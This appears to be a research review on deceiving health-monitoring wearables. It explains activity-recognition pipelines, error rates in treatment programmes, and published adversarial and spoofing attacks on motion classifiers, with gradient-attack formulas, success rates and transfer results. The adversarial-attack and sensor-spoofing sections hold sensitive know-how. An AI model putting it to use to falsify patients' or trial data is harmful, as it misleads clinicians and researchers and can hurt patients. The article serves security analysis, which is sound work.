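# Fooling health-monitoring wearables and apps: risks to treatment and clinical trials, and the checks that limit them

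## How behaviour is monitored and what depends on the readings

Wearable health monitors are watches, wristbands, chest straps and phones that record a person's movement and bodily signals. Software uses these recordings to infer what the person is doing, usually by classifying short windows of motion signals. This method, called activity recognition, is familiar from step counting, and researchers have also applied it to behaviours that matter in treatment, including eating, smoking, taking medicine and using opioids.

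A watch measures the wrist rising, turning and coming down again, and eating or smoking is inferred from that movement. The inference can be wrong by accident or because someone deliberately caused the error, perhaps a patient who wants to hide that they smoked or a stranger who tampers with the signal.

Wearable readings still have modest consequences in routine care. Straight Arrow News, in *Smartwatches are getting smarter. Is healthcare ready?*, reports that much wearable data stays inside company platforms with no link to health records, and that few physicians have the time or the wish to sift through it. The readings matter more in programmes built around them, such as stop-smoking treatments, diet studies and the monitoring of opioid use, and false readings do most of their harm there.

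### From a moving wrist to a decision

*A Comparison of Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques for Activity Recognition* (Baldominos, Cervantes and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual design as an "activity recognition chain", a term from a 2014 paper by Bulling and colleagues. The software cleans the signal, cuts it into pieces, summarises each piece and classifies it. Phones and wrist devices both use these steps. *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a public dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, holds recordings from 30 volunteers who walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down with a phone at the waist.

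An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes and a gyroscope measures rotation about three, and the phone read both 50 times a second (50 Hz). Other systems sample more slowly. The watch app in *A Robust Cross-Platform Solution With the Sense2Quit System*, which detects smoking gestures, samples at about 20 Hz. *Recognition of eating episodes via commercial smartwatch sensors analysis* (Vedovelli, Bhuyan and colleagues, 2026) used 5 Hz data from a Garmin watch. Filters then remove noise. One of them also separates gravity from the body's own movement. Because gravity shifts only slowly as the device tilts, the part of the acceleration signal below 0.3 Hz is treated as gravity and the rest as movement.

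Next the software cuts the stream into windows. Each window in the UCI data holds 128 consecutive readings, taken at 50 a second, so it lasts 2.56 seconds. Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so a new one starts every 1.28 seconds, or about 2,800 times an hour. The dataset provides 561 features for each window, which are summary numbers that describe how the signal varies over time and which frequencies it contains. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, uses those features to assign a label such as "walking". A convolutional neural network can work from the raw readings instead, but it is not always the better choice. When Baldominos and colleagues compared methods on thirteen activities, an ensemble of decision trees using features from the wrist sensor beat the neural networks they tried.

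*A Real-Time Eating Detection System for Capturing Eating Moments* (Morshed, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) shows how to get from labels for two or three seconds of movement to detecting a meal. A smartwatch sent its readings to a phone, where a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) classified three-second windows as eating gestures or something else. An earlier design, which the researchers rebuilt as a baseline, had confused eating with brushing, combing and talking on the phone, since all of these bring a hand to the head. Features that captured the order of the movement helped, because the hand goes back down after a bite but stays up during a phone call.

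A rule then grouped the labels into events, counting 20 eating gestures within 15 minutes as a meal. A 25-minute span detected meals better in tests, but Morshed and colleagues chose the shorter one to reach people while they were still eating, or nearly so. *Enabling Eating Detection in a Free-living Environment* uses a similar cutoff with longer windows, typically five minutes each. In Morshed's system, the decision that followed a detected meal was to send the wearer a short questionnaire about the food and who they were eating with. In a treatment programme, the decision might instead be to warn the patient or message a clinician.

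Because of the joining rule, changing the label of one window usually doesn't change whether a meal is recorded. A person who wants to hide or fake a meal has to change enough labels to move the count across the cutoff. An attack that works well on single windows may therefore have less effect on events, or more if it affects many windows in a row.

### Misses and false alarms

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a detector works. Sensitivity is the share of true events it finds, and specificity is the share of non-events it leaves unflagged.

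Vedovelli and colleagues filmed volunteers eating four meals in a university cafeteria and tested each person with a model trained only on data from the others. People were eating in 26.9% of the five-second windows, and the best-balanced model had a sensitivity of 0.593 and a specificity of 0.692. In 1,000 such windows, about 269 would contain eating, of which the model would detect about 160 and miss 109. It would also wrongly flag about 225 of the 731 windows without eating, so about two in five of the 385 flagged windows would actually contain eating.

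The proportion of flags that are real depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If the wearer leaves the cafeteria and eats in only 5% of windows, fewer than one flag in ten would be real at the same sensitivity and specificity. Rare behaviours are hard for any detector to flag reliably, and smoking a cigarette or taking a daily pill takes up very little of the day.

The system of Morshed and colleagues appears far more accurate. Over three weeks with 28 college students, it detected 1,259 of 1,305 meals, a sensitivity of 96%, and 80% of its detections were correct. But these figures are based on whole meals, while the other study's are based on windows, and a rule that pools many gestures can detect a meal even when many of those gestures are mislabelled. A claim that a device is "96% accurate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the device was counting.

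### What the event is for

Whether a miss or a false alarm does more harm depends on how the reading is used. The simplest use is feedback to the patient. Bold, Mestre and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility and efficacy of a real-time smoking intervention using wearable technology*, gave 18 smokers in treatment a wristband that vibrated after about two or three puffs. The vibration was meant to make them notice they were smoking, because people often light up without thinking. The wearers confirmed 89.4% of the detections and rejected 10.5%. A false alarm here is a nuisance, but the wearer recognises it at once. A miss does more harm because the treatment relies on the wearer noticing the cigarette. Seventeen of the 18 added missed cigarettes by hand when they needed to.

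Other programmes use the event to time their support. A just-in-time adaptive intervention uses current sensor or self-reported data to decide when to send support and what kind. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes how the software checks a tailoring variable, such as the person's stress, at each decision point, say every two hours. An if-then decision rule then picks the response, which may be to send nothing. Many programmes decide far more often. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, counted eleven that could act every minute, and found that most took their tailoring variables from accelerometers, phones or watches.

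False alarms here interrupt people, who start to ignore a phone that interrupts too often. Misses are worse, and they can occur without deception, as they did in *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation* (Vinci, Sutton and colleagues, 2025). The 38 participants wore a chest strap and two wrist sensors meant to trigger mindfulness exercises according to the wearer's mood and smoking. Technical problems kept the system from detecting smoking and strong negative mood as planned. The researchers could analyse only calm moments and moments without smoking, so they learned nothing about support sent when a person trying to quit most needs it.

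Contingency management is treatment that rewards verified behaviour, such as a drug-negative test, and an event detected by a sensor could in principle serve as the verification. If the programme pays for taking a pill, a false detection leads to payment for a pill that nobody took, and a missed detection deprives an honest patient of payment. If it pays for not smoking, the effects are reversed, so a missed cigarette leads to an undeserved reward and a false detection takes away a deserved one. Some studies pay participants for wearing the device, whatever they do while wearing it. Vinci and colleagues paid $1.25 for each completed questionnaire if the participant had worn the equipment for at least 60% of the time since the last prompt, and $0.50 otherwise.

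The last use of the readings is as evidence in a trial, where both types of error matter and so does how they are distributed between the groups. Equal error rates in the treated and untreated groups tend to blur a real difference, while errors that are more common in one group can produce a difference that does not exist. Bold and colleagues based their main result on people's reports of smoking over the past seven days and a biological check, which measured carbon monoxide in the breath, rather than on the wristband. A biological check tests breath, saliva, urine, blood or hair to show exposure to a substance independently of the sensor. In the comparison group, three of 20 people reported a smoke-free week and the researchers could confirm one of those reports, though the other two people did not necessarily lie.

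### Ordinary failure and deliberate deception

Most wrong readings are accidental. Slides from a university workshop, CySER's *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), list the usual physical causes: random noise, a badly calibrated sensor, a device that has rotated on the body, mismatched sampling and delays. Sensors can also mistake one gesture for another. When the watch in *Validity and Feasibility of the Monitoring and Modeling Family Eating Dynamics System* detected eating, the phone asked the wearer to confirm it, and anyone who answered "no" could choose among other explanations, including smoking, using the phone, fixing one's hair and putting on sunscreen. This question helps correct honest errors but does little to stop a wearer who means to mislead, because the same person supplies both the gesture and the answer.

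Forgetting to wear the device leaves a gap in the data, and the software's treatment of such gaps affects the results. In the trial by Bold and colleagues, half of the wristband group found it hard to remember to wear the band each day. On average, the band was connected for 22.2 hours a day but worn for 8.5. A programme that counted every connected hour without a detection as smoke-free would include many hours when the band was not being worn, though patients would have been asleep for many of them. The accelerometer data also look the same whether a patient left the band on the charger or deliberately took it off before smoking.

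People also change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. A smoker who cuts down for this reason has deceived nobody, and the reading is correct, but a researcher would be wrong to take the monitored weeks as typical of unmonitored ones. Bold and colleagues dealt with this problem by giving the comparison group an identical band with its detection switched off and telling everyone that the band might notify them of their smoking.

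A deceptive wearer, by contrast, is a monitored person who deliberately produces misleading readings, with or without altering the software. In *A Machine Learning-based Approach for Collaborative Non-Adherence Detection during Opioid Abuse Surveillance*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2019) study a form of this that they call "collaborative non-adherence", in which a patient under opioid monitoring gives the sensor to somebody else. The readings may all be accurate, but they come from another person.

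### The vocabulary of attack

Computer scientists who study deliberate interference with recognition systems classify it first by when it happens. Evasion causes a trained system to give a wrong answer while it is in use. Poisoning corrupts the data or labels used to train a model. Poisoning is possible in health devices that keep learning from their wearers' answers. In the trial by Bold and colleagues, the detection algorithm used each "yes" or "no" from the wearer to adapt to that person's smoking. A smoker who kept answering "no" while smoking would give the model false labels. The trial reports no such case, and how far a few false answers would shift that algorithm is unknown.

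The best-studied form of evasion is the adversarial example, an input altered by a small computed change so that a model misclassifies it. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, set out the mathematics for motion sensors. Let $x$ be a window of readings, $y$ its true label and $f$ the classifier, with $f(x) = y$. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

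$$f(x + \delta) \neq y, \qquad |\delta_i| \leq \varepsilon \ \text{for every reading } i.$$

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make to any input value. The change is dangerous because the attacker computes it. Sah and Ghasemzadeh note that random noise fools a model far less often than an adversarial change, even when the noise is much larger.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label $t$, so that $f(x + \delta) = t$. In health monitoring, this difference corresponds fairly closely to the difference between hiding an event and inventing one. An attacker hiding a cigarette can accept any label other than smoking, while one inventing a dose of medicine needs the label for taking medicine. Targeted attacks are generally harder against a model the attacker cannot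 inspect, which gives some reason to expect that hiding an event is easier than inventing one when the attacker computes the change to the data. Inventing may well be easier for a wearer who simply moves an arm, because miming a gesture takes no technical skill.

### Who might want a false reading

Four kinds of people could have a motive, and they differ mostly in what they can reach.

| Who | Access | What they might hide | What they might invent |
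|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Their own body, the device, the answers to confirmation questions | A cigarette, drug use, a meal outside the diet | A dose of medicine, a planned meal |
| Trial participant | The same, plus knowledge of what the trial pays for | Behaviour that could cost them money or their place in the trial | Doses taken, hours of wear |
| Paid provider | Enrolment, the handing out of devices, perhaps accounts and reports | Relapses that spoil the results | Monitoring or progress that earns a fee |
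| Outsider | Public data, a model of their own, perhaps queries to the target system | An event that would have brought help | An event that brings unneeded treatment or discredits the patient |

The evidence for these rows varies in strength. Singh and colleagues took the risk of patients passing on a sensor seriously enough to build a detector for it. The outsider comes from Sah and Ghasemzadeh's threat model, in which an attacker fully controls one recognition system but can only submit inputs to the other and observe its answers. The attacker computes adversarial examples on the first system and hopes they transfer, meaning that they also fool the second. The row for paid providers rests only on the reasoning that anyone who gains money from a reading, including through insurers' discounts or programme fees, has a reason to care what it shows.

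The table also shows that patients and participants, who have the most obvious motives and the easiest access to the device, rarely have the model or the skill needed to compute an altered signal. Outsiders may have the skill, but the altered signal does no harm unless they can get it into somebody's watch, phone or data stream. Motive, skill and access would come together only if wearers and outsiders cooperated, or if an app altered the signal for the wearer.

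### The 2019 warning

The concern that these attacks could affect treatment goes back to *Adar* (2019), a conference paper by Sah and Ghasemzadeh, which showed that simple evasion attacks could cut the accuracy of one activity-recognition network from 95.1% to 3.4%. In the accompanying blog post, Sah writes that this weakness puts at risk behavioural interventions that depend on detecting diet, medication adherence, opioid dependence, smoking, hydration and physical activity, and that the effects on people's lives could be serious.

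Health monitors could plausibly share this flaw, because they use the same sensors and the same families of classifier. But the experiment did not include eating, smoking or taking pills. Its data came from an updated version of the waist-phone recordings described earlier, in which 30 people performed six general activities, and the attack assumed complete knowledge of the model. Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2024) again studied general activity recognition in *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems*.

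The warning about medicine and drugs is therefore inferred from results for walking and sitting, and that inference could fail for several reasons. Eating and smoking gestures are brief and vary from person to person, which might make them easier to disguise than a steady walk, or might make the detector so unreliable that an attack adds little. The rule that joins windows into events might filter out the false labels. The attacker might also never get the altered signal into the device. A direct test would use a detector of pills, cigarettes or meals, give the attacker only the access a real person would have, and count how many events and decisions were wrong.

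## Computed changes to the sensor signal

Training software repeatedly adjusts a classifier's internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier's answers are on labelled examples. An attacker who has a copy of the model can instead keep the weights fixed and adjust the sensor readings to increase the loss. The best-known attacks all work this way and differ mainly in how many steps they take and how they limit the size of the change.

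### One step along the gradient

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each reading in the window, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that reading went up slightly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for image classifiers, uses only the direction of each slope:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

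Here $J$ is the loss, $\nabla_x J$ is its gradient with respect to the readings, and $y$ is the true label. The sign function turns each slope into +1 or −1, so every reading moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the chosen label $t$ and moves the readings so that this loss falls:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, t)\big)$$

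A very simple detector shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 384 readings in a window (128 moments on three axes) by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, then adds the results to get a score. It flags the window as eating if the score is above zero. If an attacker can change each reading by at most 0.05, changing one reading moves the score by at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. But the attacker can choose the direction of each change so that all 384 push the score the same way, moving it by up to 0.384. A window with a score of 0.3 would then drop to −0.084 and no longer be flagged.

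Random noise of the same size moves the score far less. If a coin toss decides whether each reading goes up or down by 0.05, most of the changes cancel out, and the standard deviation of the total change in the score is 0.001 × √384, or about 0.02. A change of 0.3 would be 15 standard deviations from the average, which in practice never happens. For noise to move the score by 0.384 in a typical case, it would have to be about 20 times larger, or nearly 1 per reading, which would hide the signal in data scaled to run from −1 to 1.

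The effect of a computed change grows in proportion to the number of readings, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. Long windows and extra sensors add readings, so they help the attacker. An attacker who controls only one of the three axes can still move this detector's score by 0.128, about six times the typical effect of noise on all three.

A neural network often responds to small changes in its input much as if it were simply adding up weighted readings. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this near-linear behaviour, combined with a large number of inputs, explains why networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, according to *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a preprint by Kurniawan, Siregar and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed.

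### Many small steps

The iterative form, called the basic iterative method, repeats the same move in small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_k, y)\big)\big\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ is usually the budget divided by the number of steps. The clipping function keeps each reading within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. On the simple detector above, fifty small steps produce the same signal as one large step because the slopes are the same everywhere. In a neural network, the slopes change as the signal changes, so a single large step can overshoot.

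The difference can be very large when the attacker wants a particular label. In *STAR-RL*, another preprint without peer review, Kurniawan (2026) tried to make a three-device activity recogniser assign a chosen wrong label to windows of sensor data. The single-step method succeeded 6% of the time, while projected gradient descent, which is closely related to the iterative method, succeeded 88.6% of the time. Another variant adds momentum, so each step also follows the direction of earlier ones and is less likely to get stuck.

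### The smallest change that works

The sign methods fix a budget and then tend to spend all of it. The Carlini-Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces the label the attacker wants:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x') + \kappa,\ 0\Big)$$

The first term is the size of the change, computed as the sum of the squared changes to the readings. In the second term, $z_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, before conversion to a probability. This term stays positive until the score for the chosen label $t$ exceeds every other label's score by a margin $\kappa$. It then becomes zero, leaving only the size of the change to reduce. The constant $c$ sets how much weight is given to reaching the chosen label relative to keeping the change small, and the attacker usually finds a good value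 by trying several.

In Kurniawan's comparison, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the chosen label for 69% of windows. Its successful changes were about a quarter as large as those of projected gradient descent, measured as the square root of the summed squares. It took 2.7 seconds per window on a desktop graphics card, compared with 0.36 seconds for projected gradient descent.

### The first results on wearables

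In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh attacked two activity-recognition models. Accuracy fell from 95.1% to 3.4% for a deep neural network and from 93.1% to 16.8% for a convolutional network. Random guessing among six activities would be right about 17% of the time, so the convolutional network did roughly as well as guessing and the other did far worse. Noise that only hid the signal would not normally push a model below guessing, because the model would still sometimes pick the right label by chance.

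These early figures showed that the weakness exists in motion data, though only for an attacker who knows the model completely. *Adar* also tested adversarial training, in which a model learns from both altered and clean windows.

### Attacking a model the attacker cannot see

An outsider might not have the model inside a patient's watch but could train a similar one on public data. In a 2020 preprint, published in revised form in a journal in 2024, Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested how well altered windows transfer from one model to another. They use "source" for the model on which the attacker computes the altered windows and "target" for the hidden model that receives them.

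Sah and Ghasemzadeh used accelerometer recordings from three public datasets: the UCI phone data, MHEALTH and Daily Log. In MHEALTH, ten people wore sensors on the chest, right wrist and left ankle during exercises and everyday movements. In Daily Log, seven people went about their normal routine and chose where on the body to carry the device. Sah and Ghasemzadeh rescaled all the data to run from −1 to 1 and used windows of 2.56 seconds.

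The first experiment kept the data the same and changed the type of model. The source was a small neural network, and the targets were a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier, logistic regression and a support vector classifier. The targeted attack aimed for "sitting". With the iterative attack and a budget of 0.5, Sah and Ghasemzadeh found the following success rates.

| Data | Any wrong label, source network | Any wrong label, other five models | "Sitting", source network | "Sitting", other five models |
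|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | 99.8% | 84–90% | 99.3% | 25–42% |
| MHEALTH | 97.0% | 80–86% | 98.5% | 5–72% |
| Daily Log | 89.4% | 52–80% | 92.3% | 0.1–6% |

On the source network, the targeted attack did about as well as the untargeted one. It did worse only when the altered windows were tested on another model. Two models trained on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so a change that stops one from labeling a window "walking" will often stop the other too. But the second model may give the window a different wrong label, because the boundaries between the other labels differ between models.

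The Carlini-Wagner attack almost always fooled the network it was computed against but transferred poorly to other models. On the UCI data, it made them mislabel only 7% to 44% of windows. This is probably because the attack seeks the smallest change that works, which ends just past the source model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further away. An attacker who wants the change to transfer will usually have to make it larger, and so easier to notice.

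The source model does not have to be a neural network. When Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed altered UCI windows on the nearest-neighbour classifier, 77% to 90% of them fooled each of the six models. Altered windows computed on the decision tree worked poorly on the other models.

Transfer was weakest in the Daily Log data, which most resemble the conditions of health monitoring. Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that the noise of daily life leads different models to learn different patterns. They also note that the other two datasets had been filtered for noise and this one had not. Nobody tested these explanations separately, so the result gives some reason to expect weaker transfer to health monitors but does not prove it.

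### Other people, other places on the body

In the second experiment, the researchers split the people in each dataset into two halves and trained a convolutional network on each half. An attacker who trains a model on volunteers and then attacks a patient's device would be in a similar position. Altered windows from one half often made the other half's model give wrong labels, though less often in the Daily Log data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh describe the targeted attacks as unsuccessful in all three datasets.

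The models did not transfer well to new people either. The network trained on half of the MHEALTH volunteers correctly labelled 99.7% of that half's windows but 66.6% of the other half's. For Daily Log, accuracy fell from 81.7% to 25.3%. Sah and Ghasemzadeh argue that a lack of shared features limits both recognition and attack. When two models rely on similar features, the target model labels the source's clean data well but is also vulnerable to its altered data.

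The third experiment used the three MHEALTH sensors to move the attack from one part of the body to another. From chest to ankle, untargeted attacks succeeded 0% to 40% of the time, depending on the method and budget, and targeted attacks almost never did. From ankle to wrist, untargeted success reached 98%, but no targeted attack succeeded. The exception was wrist to chest, where more than 90% of altered windows could receive a wrong label and up to 80% received the chosen label, "sitting".

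The researchers attribute the exception to distance, since the wrist is nearer to the chest than the ankle is. They may be right, but their measurements give this explanation little support. The chest model correctly labelled 23.6% of clean wrist windows, and the figures for the other two pairs were 18.8% and 19.9%. All three are low (guessing among eleven activities would give about 9%) and close together, so shared features don't obviously explain a jump from 0% to 80%. The researchers tested only three pairs, each in one direction.

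The wrist-to-chest exception also depends on how the researchers counted successes. The preprint's formula counts every altered window that ends up with the wrong label, which would include mistakes the model makes without an attack. The chest model mislabels about three quarters of clean wrist windows. In the journal version, Sah and Ghasemzadeh count only windows that the target model labeled correctly before they were altered. They may have used this stricter rule in the preprint too, because some of its scores are too low to include ordinary mistakes. If so, the wrist-to-chest score covers only the roughly one quarter of wrist windows that the chest model labeled correctly when clean.

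### Other datasets

The last experiment changed everything at once, including the people, devices, placement and processing. It most closely resembles an attack on a commercial product by an outsider who has public data. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used UCI as the source and MHEALTH as the target. Untargeted success stayed below 0.2% at a budget of 0.1 and reached at most 40.2% at a budget of 0.9. Targeted success was 0% with all five attack methods at all four budgets, although some of the same altered windows had fooled the source model every time.

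The attack from Daily Log to UCI did better. Its best untargeted rate was 82.5%, again at the largest budget, and its best targeted rate was about 12%. The targeted rate seems at least partly accidental. At the smallest budget, the single-step attack changed the classification of 0.4% of windows to "sitting" on the model used to compute it, and 11.5% on the UCI model, which the attacker had not used. A true transfer attack should not do so much better on the second model than on the first. More likely, the disturbance happened to push windows towards "sitting" in the UCI model.

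### Hiding an event and inventing one

An attacker can hide an event by causing any wrong label, but inventing an event requires a particular label. If health monitors behaved like the models in these experiments, an outsider who did not know the system could often hide an event but would usually fail to invent one. In treatment, such attacks would then be more likely to make a monitor miss a relapse or a meal than record a pill the patient never took.

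That conclusion depends on how many labels the system has. The experiments used between six and eleven activities, so there were several wrong labels and only one was the target. Many health detectors have only two labels, such as "eating gesture" and "something else" in the meal detector of Morshed and colleagues. With two labels, the only wrong label is the one the attacker wants, so untargeted and targeted attacks are the same. Changing one label to the other could still be easier than the reverse, depending on where the designers set the threshold, but we can't tell which is easier from the transfer results.

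The rule that joins windows into events can even reverse the advantage. Morshed's system recorded a meal after 20 eating gestures within 15 minutes. Suppose a real meal would produce 40. To hide it, the attacker has to remove at least 21. An attack that works on 85% of windows would leave about 6, but one that works on 40% would leave 24, and the system would still record the meal. Inventing a meal requires a much lower success rate. Fifteen minutes contain 300 three-second windows if they don't overlap, and the attacker needs the false label in only 20 of them, or about 7%. A targeted attack with a low success rate on single windows could therefore be enough if the attacker can alter the data for 15 minutes. An attack with a success rate of 0%, as from UCI to MHEALTH, would fail however long it continued.

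### Control of only some sensors

The attacks described so far changed every reading that the model received. In a system with several devices, an attacker who takes over one of them leaves the others intact. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata (2022), in *Experiments on Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Model Using Multimodal Sensors*, tested whether this makes the system safer, using a model that combined the chest, wrist and ankle devices in MHEALTH. The attacker could read and change only the ankle data, which made up 9 of the 23 channels.

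The researchers trained a second neural network, the generator, to take in the ankle signal and produce a change that would make the whole system output a chosen label, instead of computing a new change for each window. Training the generator required the chest and wrist signals from the same moment, or estimates of them. In the case most favourable to the attacker, the true signals were available during training but not during the attack. In the other cases, a third network, trained on data from either five or three other people, estimated them from the ankle signal.

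When the attacker had the true signals, every attempt to turn raising the arms into bending the knees succeeded. Turning jogging into running was the hardest change, but more than half of those attempts still worked. The attack succeeded less often as the estimates of the signals got worse. With the poorest estimates, the attacker could still often turn raising the arms into walking, but mostly failed to turn it into jogging or jumping. Kurniawan and colleagues traced the difference to the sensors the model used for each label. The model recognised walking largely from the ankle signal, so the attacker could supply the necessary evidence alone. For jogging, the attack also depended on the signals from the untouched sensors.

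Two choices in this experiment favoured the attacker. The generator trained on an accurate copy of the target model, and the attacker took over the ankle sensor, which was the most informative device. A model using only the ankle data recognised between 88% and 99% of examples of each activity, while one using only the chest data recognised 48% of standing examples and 54% of sitting examples.

In a 2025 preprint, Kurniawan and colleagues further limited the attacker to one sensor type on one device at a time, such as the wrist gyroscope, so the attacker controlled only two or three channels. The attack used an iterative method with momentum, then a version of Carlini-Wagner if that failed. It produced the chosen label in 96.5% of attempts. The rate was 91.0% through the wrist's magnetometer, which senses direction relative to the earth's magnetic field, and 99.8% through the ankle accelerometer.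 Altered data designed for one sensor worked much less well on another. It succeeded 28% to 42% of the time between sensors of the same type, and about 3% of the time when the source was the chest's heart-signal sensor.

The success rate also depended on the target label. The changes could always produce the labels for climbing stairs, bending the knees and jumping, but those for sitting, lying down and walking had success rates of 87% to 92%. In this system, adding vigorous movement to the record was easier than adding rest.

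Kurniawan's 2026 preprint, *STAR-RL*, spread the changes over all the sensor types and tried to put more of them where the signal is naturally noisy. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) chose among four attack methods during the attack. The attack succeeded on 95.2% of 500 windows of sensor data. For each activity, however, the attacker picked the wrong label that the model was already most likely to give, which someone faking a dose of medicine couldn't do because they need one particular label. Without that choice, the rate fell to 89.8%.

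*STAR-RL* gives only weak evidence that its changes to the signal are hard to detect. Kurniawan presents it as a success that 51.35% of the change, measured by its squared size, went to the noisier sensors. Those sensors account for 12 of the 23 channels, or 52.2%, so an even spread would have put slightly more of the change there. The study did not test whether a tampering detector would detect the change.

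The high percentages in these three studies also come from tests on very few people. Ade Kurniawan led all three studies. Each uses the MHEALTH dataset, with volunteers 9 and 10 set aside for testing. In *STAR-RL*, all 500 test windows came from volunteer 10. The studies show that a model can fail in this way, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would fail across a population of patients.

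### How large the changes are

It is more useful to compare an adversarial change to accelerometer data with the range of the data than to ask whether a person would notice it. Researchers who work on images often call adversarial changes imperceptible, but hardly anyone looks at a patient's raw accelerometer trace. Sah and Ghasemzadeh used budgets from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale 2 units wide, so each reading could move by up to 5% to 45% of the full range, depending on the budget. If an axis had recorded accelerations from −2 g to 2 g, the smallest budget would allow a change of 0.2 g, and a budget of 0.5 would allow 1 g, which is equal to the pull of gravity.

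An attacker with full access to the model can fool it with small changes to the signal. At a budget of 0.1, the iterative attack fooled the UCI network 86.9% of the time. The same attack at the same budget worked 0.2% of the time against a model trained on other data. The attacks that transferred well between datasets all used budgets so large that a simple plausibility check might catch the altered signals.

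In the experiment that changed only the type of model, the attacker altered 45 summary features, not the sensor readings. These features depend on each other (an average can't exceed a maximum, for example), so a set of altered features may not match any signal that a sensor could produce. To use such a set, the attacker would have to break into the software and change the features after it calculates them.

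The preprints also used large budgets. Kurniawan and colleagues allowed changes of 0.6 on data they had scaled to run from 0 to 1. They call the attacks stealthy because the average change was 1.7% of the data's range. They got this figure by dividing 23.1, the combined size of the change over the whole window, by 1,359.75, which cannot be the range of the scaled data. A window from a three-channel sensor contains 1,500 readings, so if the 23.1 refers to scaled data, it amounts to a change of about 0.6 in each reading, which is the entire budget. In *STAR-RL*, the budgets ran from 0.8 to 2.0 standard deviations of each channel. In their 2022 experiment, Kurniawan and colleagues set the budget at 0.3 and did not state the scale.

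The best evidence that a targeted change can be small comes from *STAR-RL*, which used the Carlini-Wagner attack as a comparison method. Kurniawan's successful changes with this attack had an average size of 5.32 over a window of 11,500 standardised values, or about 0.05 standard deviations per value if spread evenly. A check on the range of the readings would be unlikely to detect a change that small. The attack had complete access to the model and targeted the easiest wrong label.

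### Getting the change into the data

All of these experiments altered stored sensor readings on a computer, without changing how a person moved or disturbing a real sensor. To do the same to a patient's data, an attacker would have to alter the readings between the sensor and the model, for instance through a compromised device or app.

Timing would also complicate a live attack. The gradient methods need a complete window of readings, but a streaming device may send the first readings before the window is complete. The attacker would have to delay the data or predict the later readings. Kurniawan and colleagues' generator partly avoids this problem because, once trained, it produces each change from the readings received so far.

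Overlapping windows also make an attack on a live stream harder. In the UCI data each reading belongs to two windows, and in the 2025 preprint, where a ten-second window starts every second, it belongs to ten. The experiments altered each window separately. In a live stream, a change to one reading appears in every window that contains it, and the best change for one window may be wrong for the next. An attacker who could alter the windows inside the software would not have this problem, but could perhaps replace the final label instead of computing changes to the signal.

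*Adar*, the transfer experiments and the three studies led by Kurniawan tested only general activities. None attacked a detector of pill-taking, eating or smoking, the behaviours that matter most in treatment. The closest movement in their data to bringing a hand to the mouth is raising the arms in front of the body. Kurniawan, Ohsita and Murata made their model always misclassify that movement as bending the knees, but through an ankle sensor, which a wrist-worn system for detecting pill-taking or smoking does not have.

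## Interference with sensors, data and training

A reading from a wrist-worn device passes through a sensor chip, a radio link, an app and usually a company's server, where a trained model turns it into an event for a clinician to see. Some newer designs add a language model that interprets the data. Someone who wants a false result could interfere at any of these points, but the access they need varies a lot. Editing a stored event requires a login but no knowledge of the model, while disturbing a radio signal requires equipment and skill but no login.

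### The motion sensor

An accelerometer chip contains a tiny mass on springs and measures how far the mass shifts when the device moves. Strong sound at the pitch where the mass naturally vibrates can shift it too, so a device lying still may report movement. An attacker can do this without altering the software, but needs a sound source near the device that is matched to its chip.

Step counts are probably the easiest readings to falsify this way, because a step counter detects a regular rise and fall in acceleration. A smoking or eating gesture would be harder to fake because it involves a sequence of different movements, and many detectors also use a gyroscope, which would have to register a matching rotation.

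Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) treat random noise and slow drift in motion readings as realistic threats, citing earlier research on sensor spoofing. Their preprint, *AegisAgent*, is about activity recognisers built around language models, and they tested on public recordings rather than on a sensor under attack. Slow drift could matter for gesture detectors because the filter that separates out gravity would not distinguish it from a tilting wrist.

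### Radio signals in the room

A watch sends processed readings to a phone, normally with encryption and error checks, so an outsider with a transmitter could probably block them far more easily than change them. Radio interference more directly affects systems that use the radio signal itself to sense the body. Wi-Fi systems infer movement from how a body disturbs the signal between a transmitter and a receiver, while millimetre-wave radar sends out radio waves of very short wavelength and analyses their reflections.

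Radio sensing systems can do some of the same monitoring as a watch without the person wearing a device. *Non-Intrusive Wireless Sensing with Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation, describes radio systems that track eating and exercise, and also examines attacks on radar recognition. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes attacks on data already inside the computer from physical attacks, which add a disturbance to the signal in the air. Physical attacks are a better guide to what an outsider could do.

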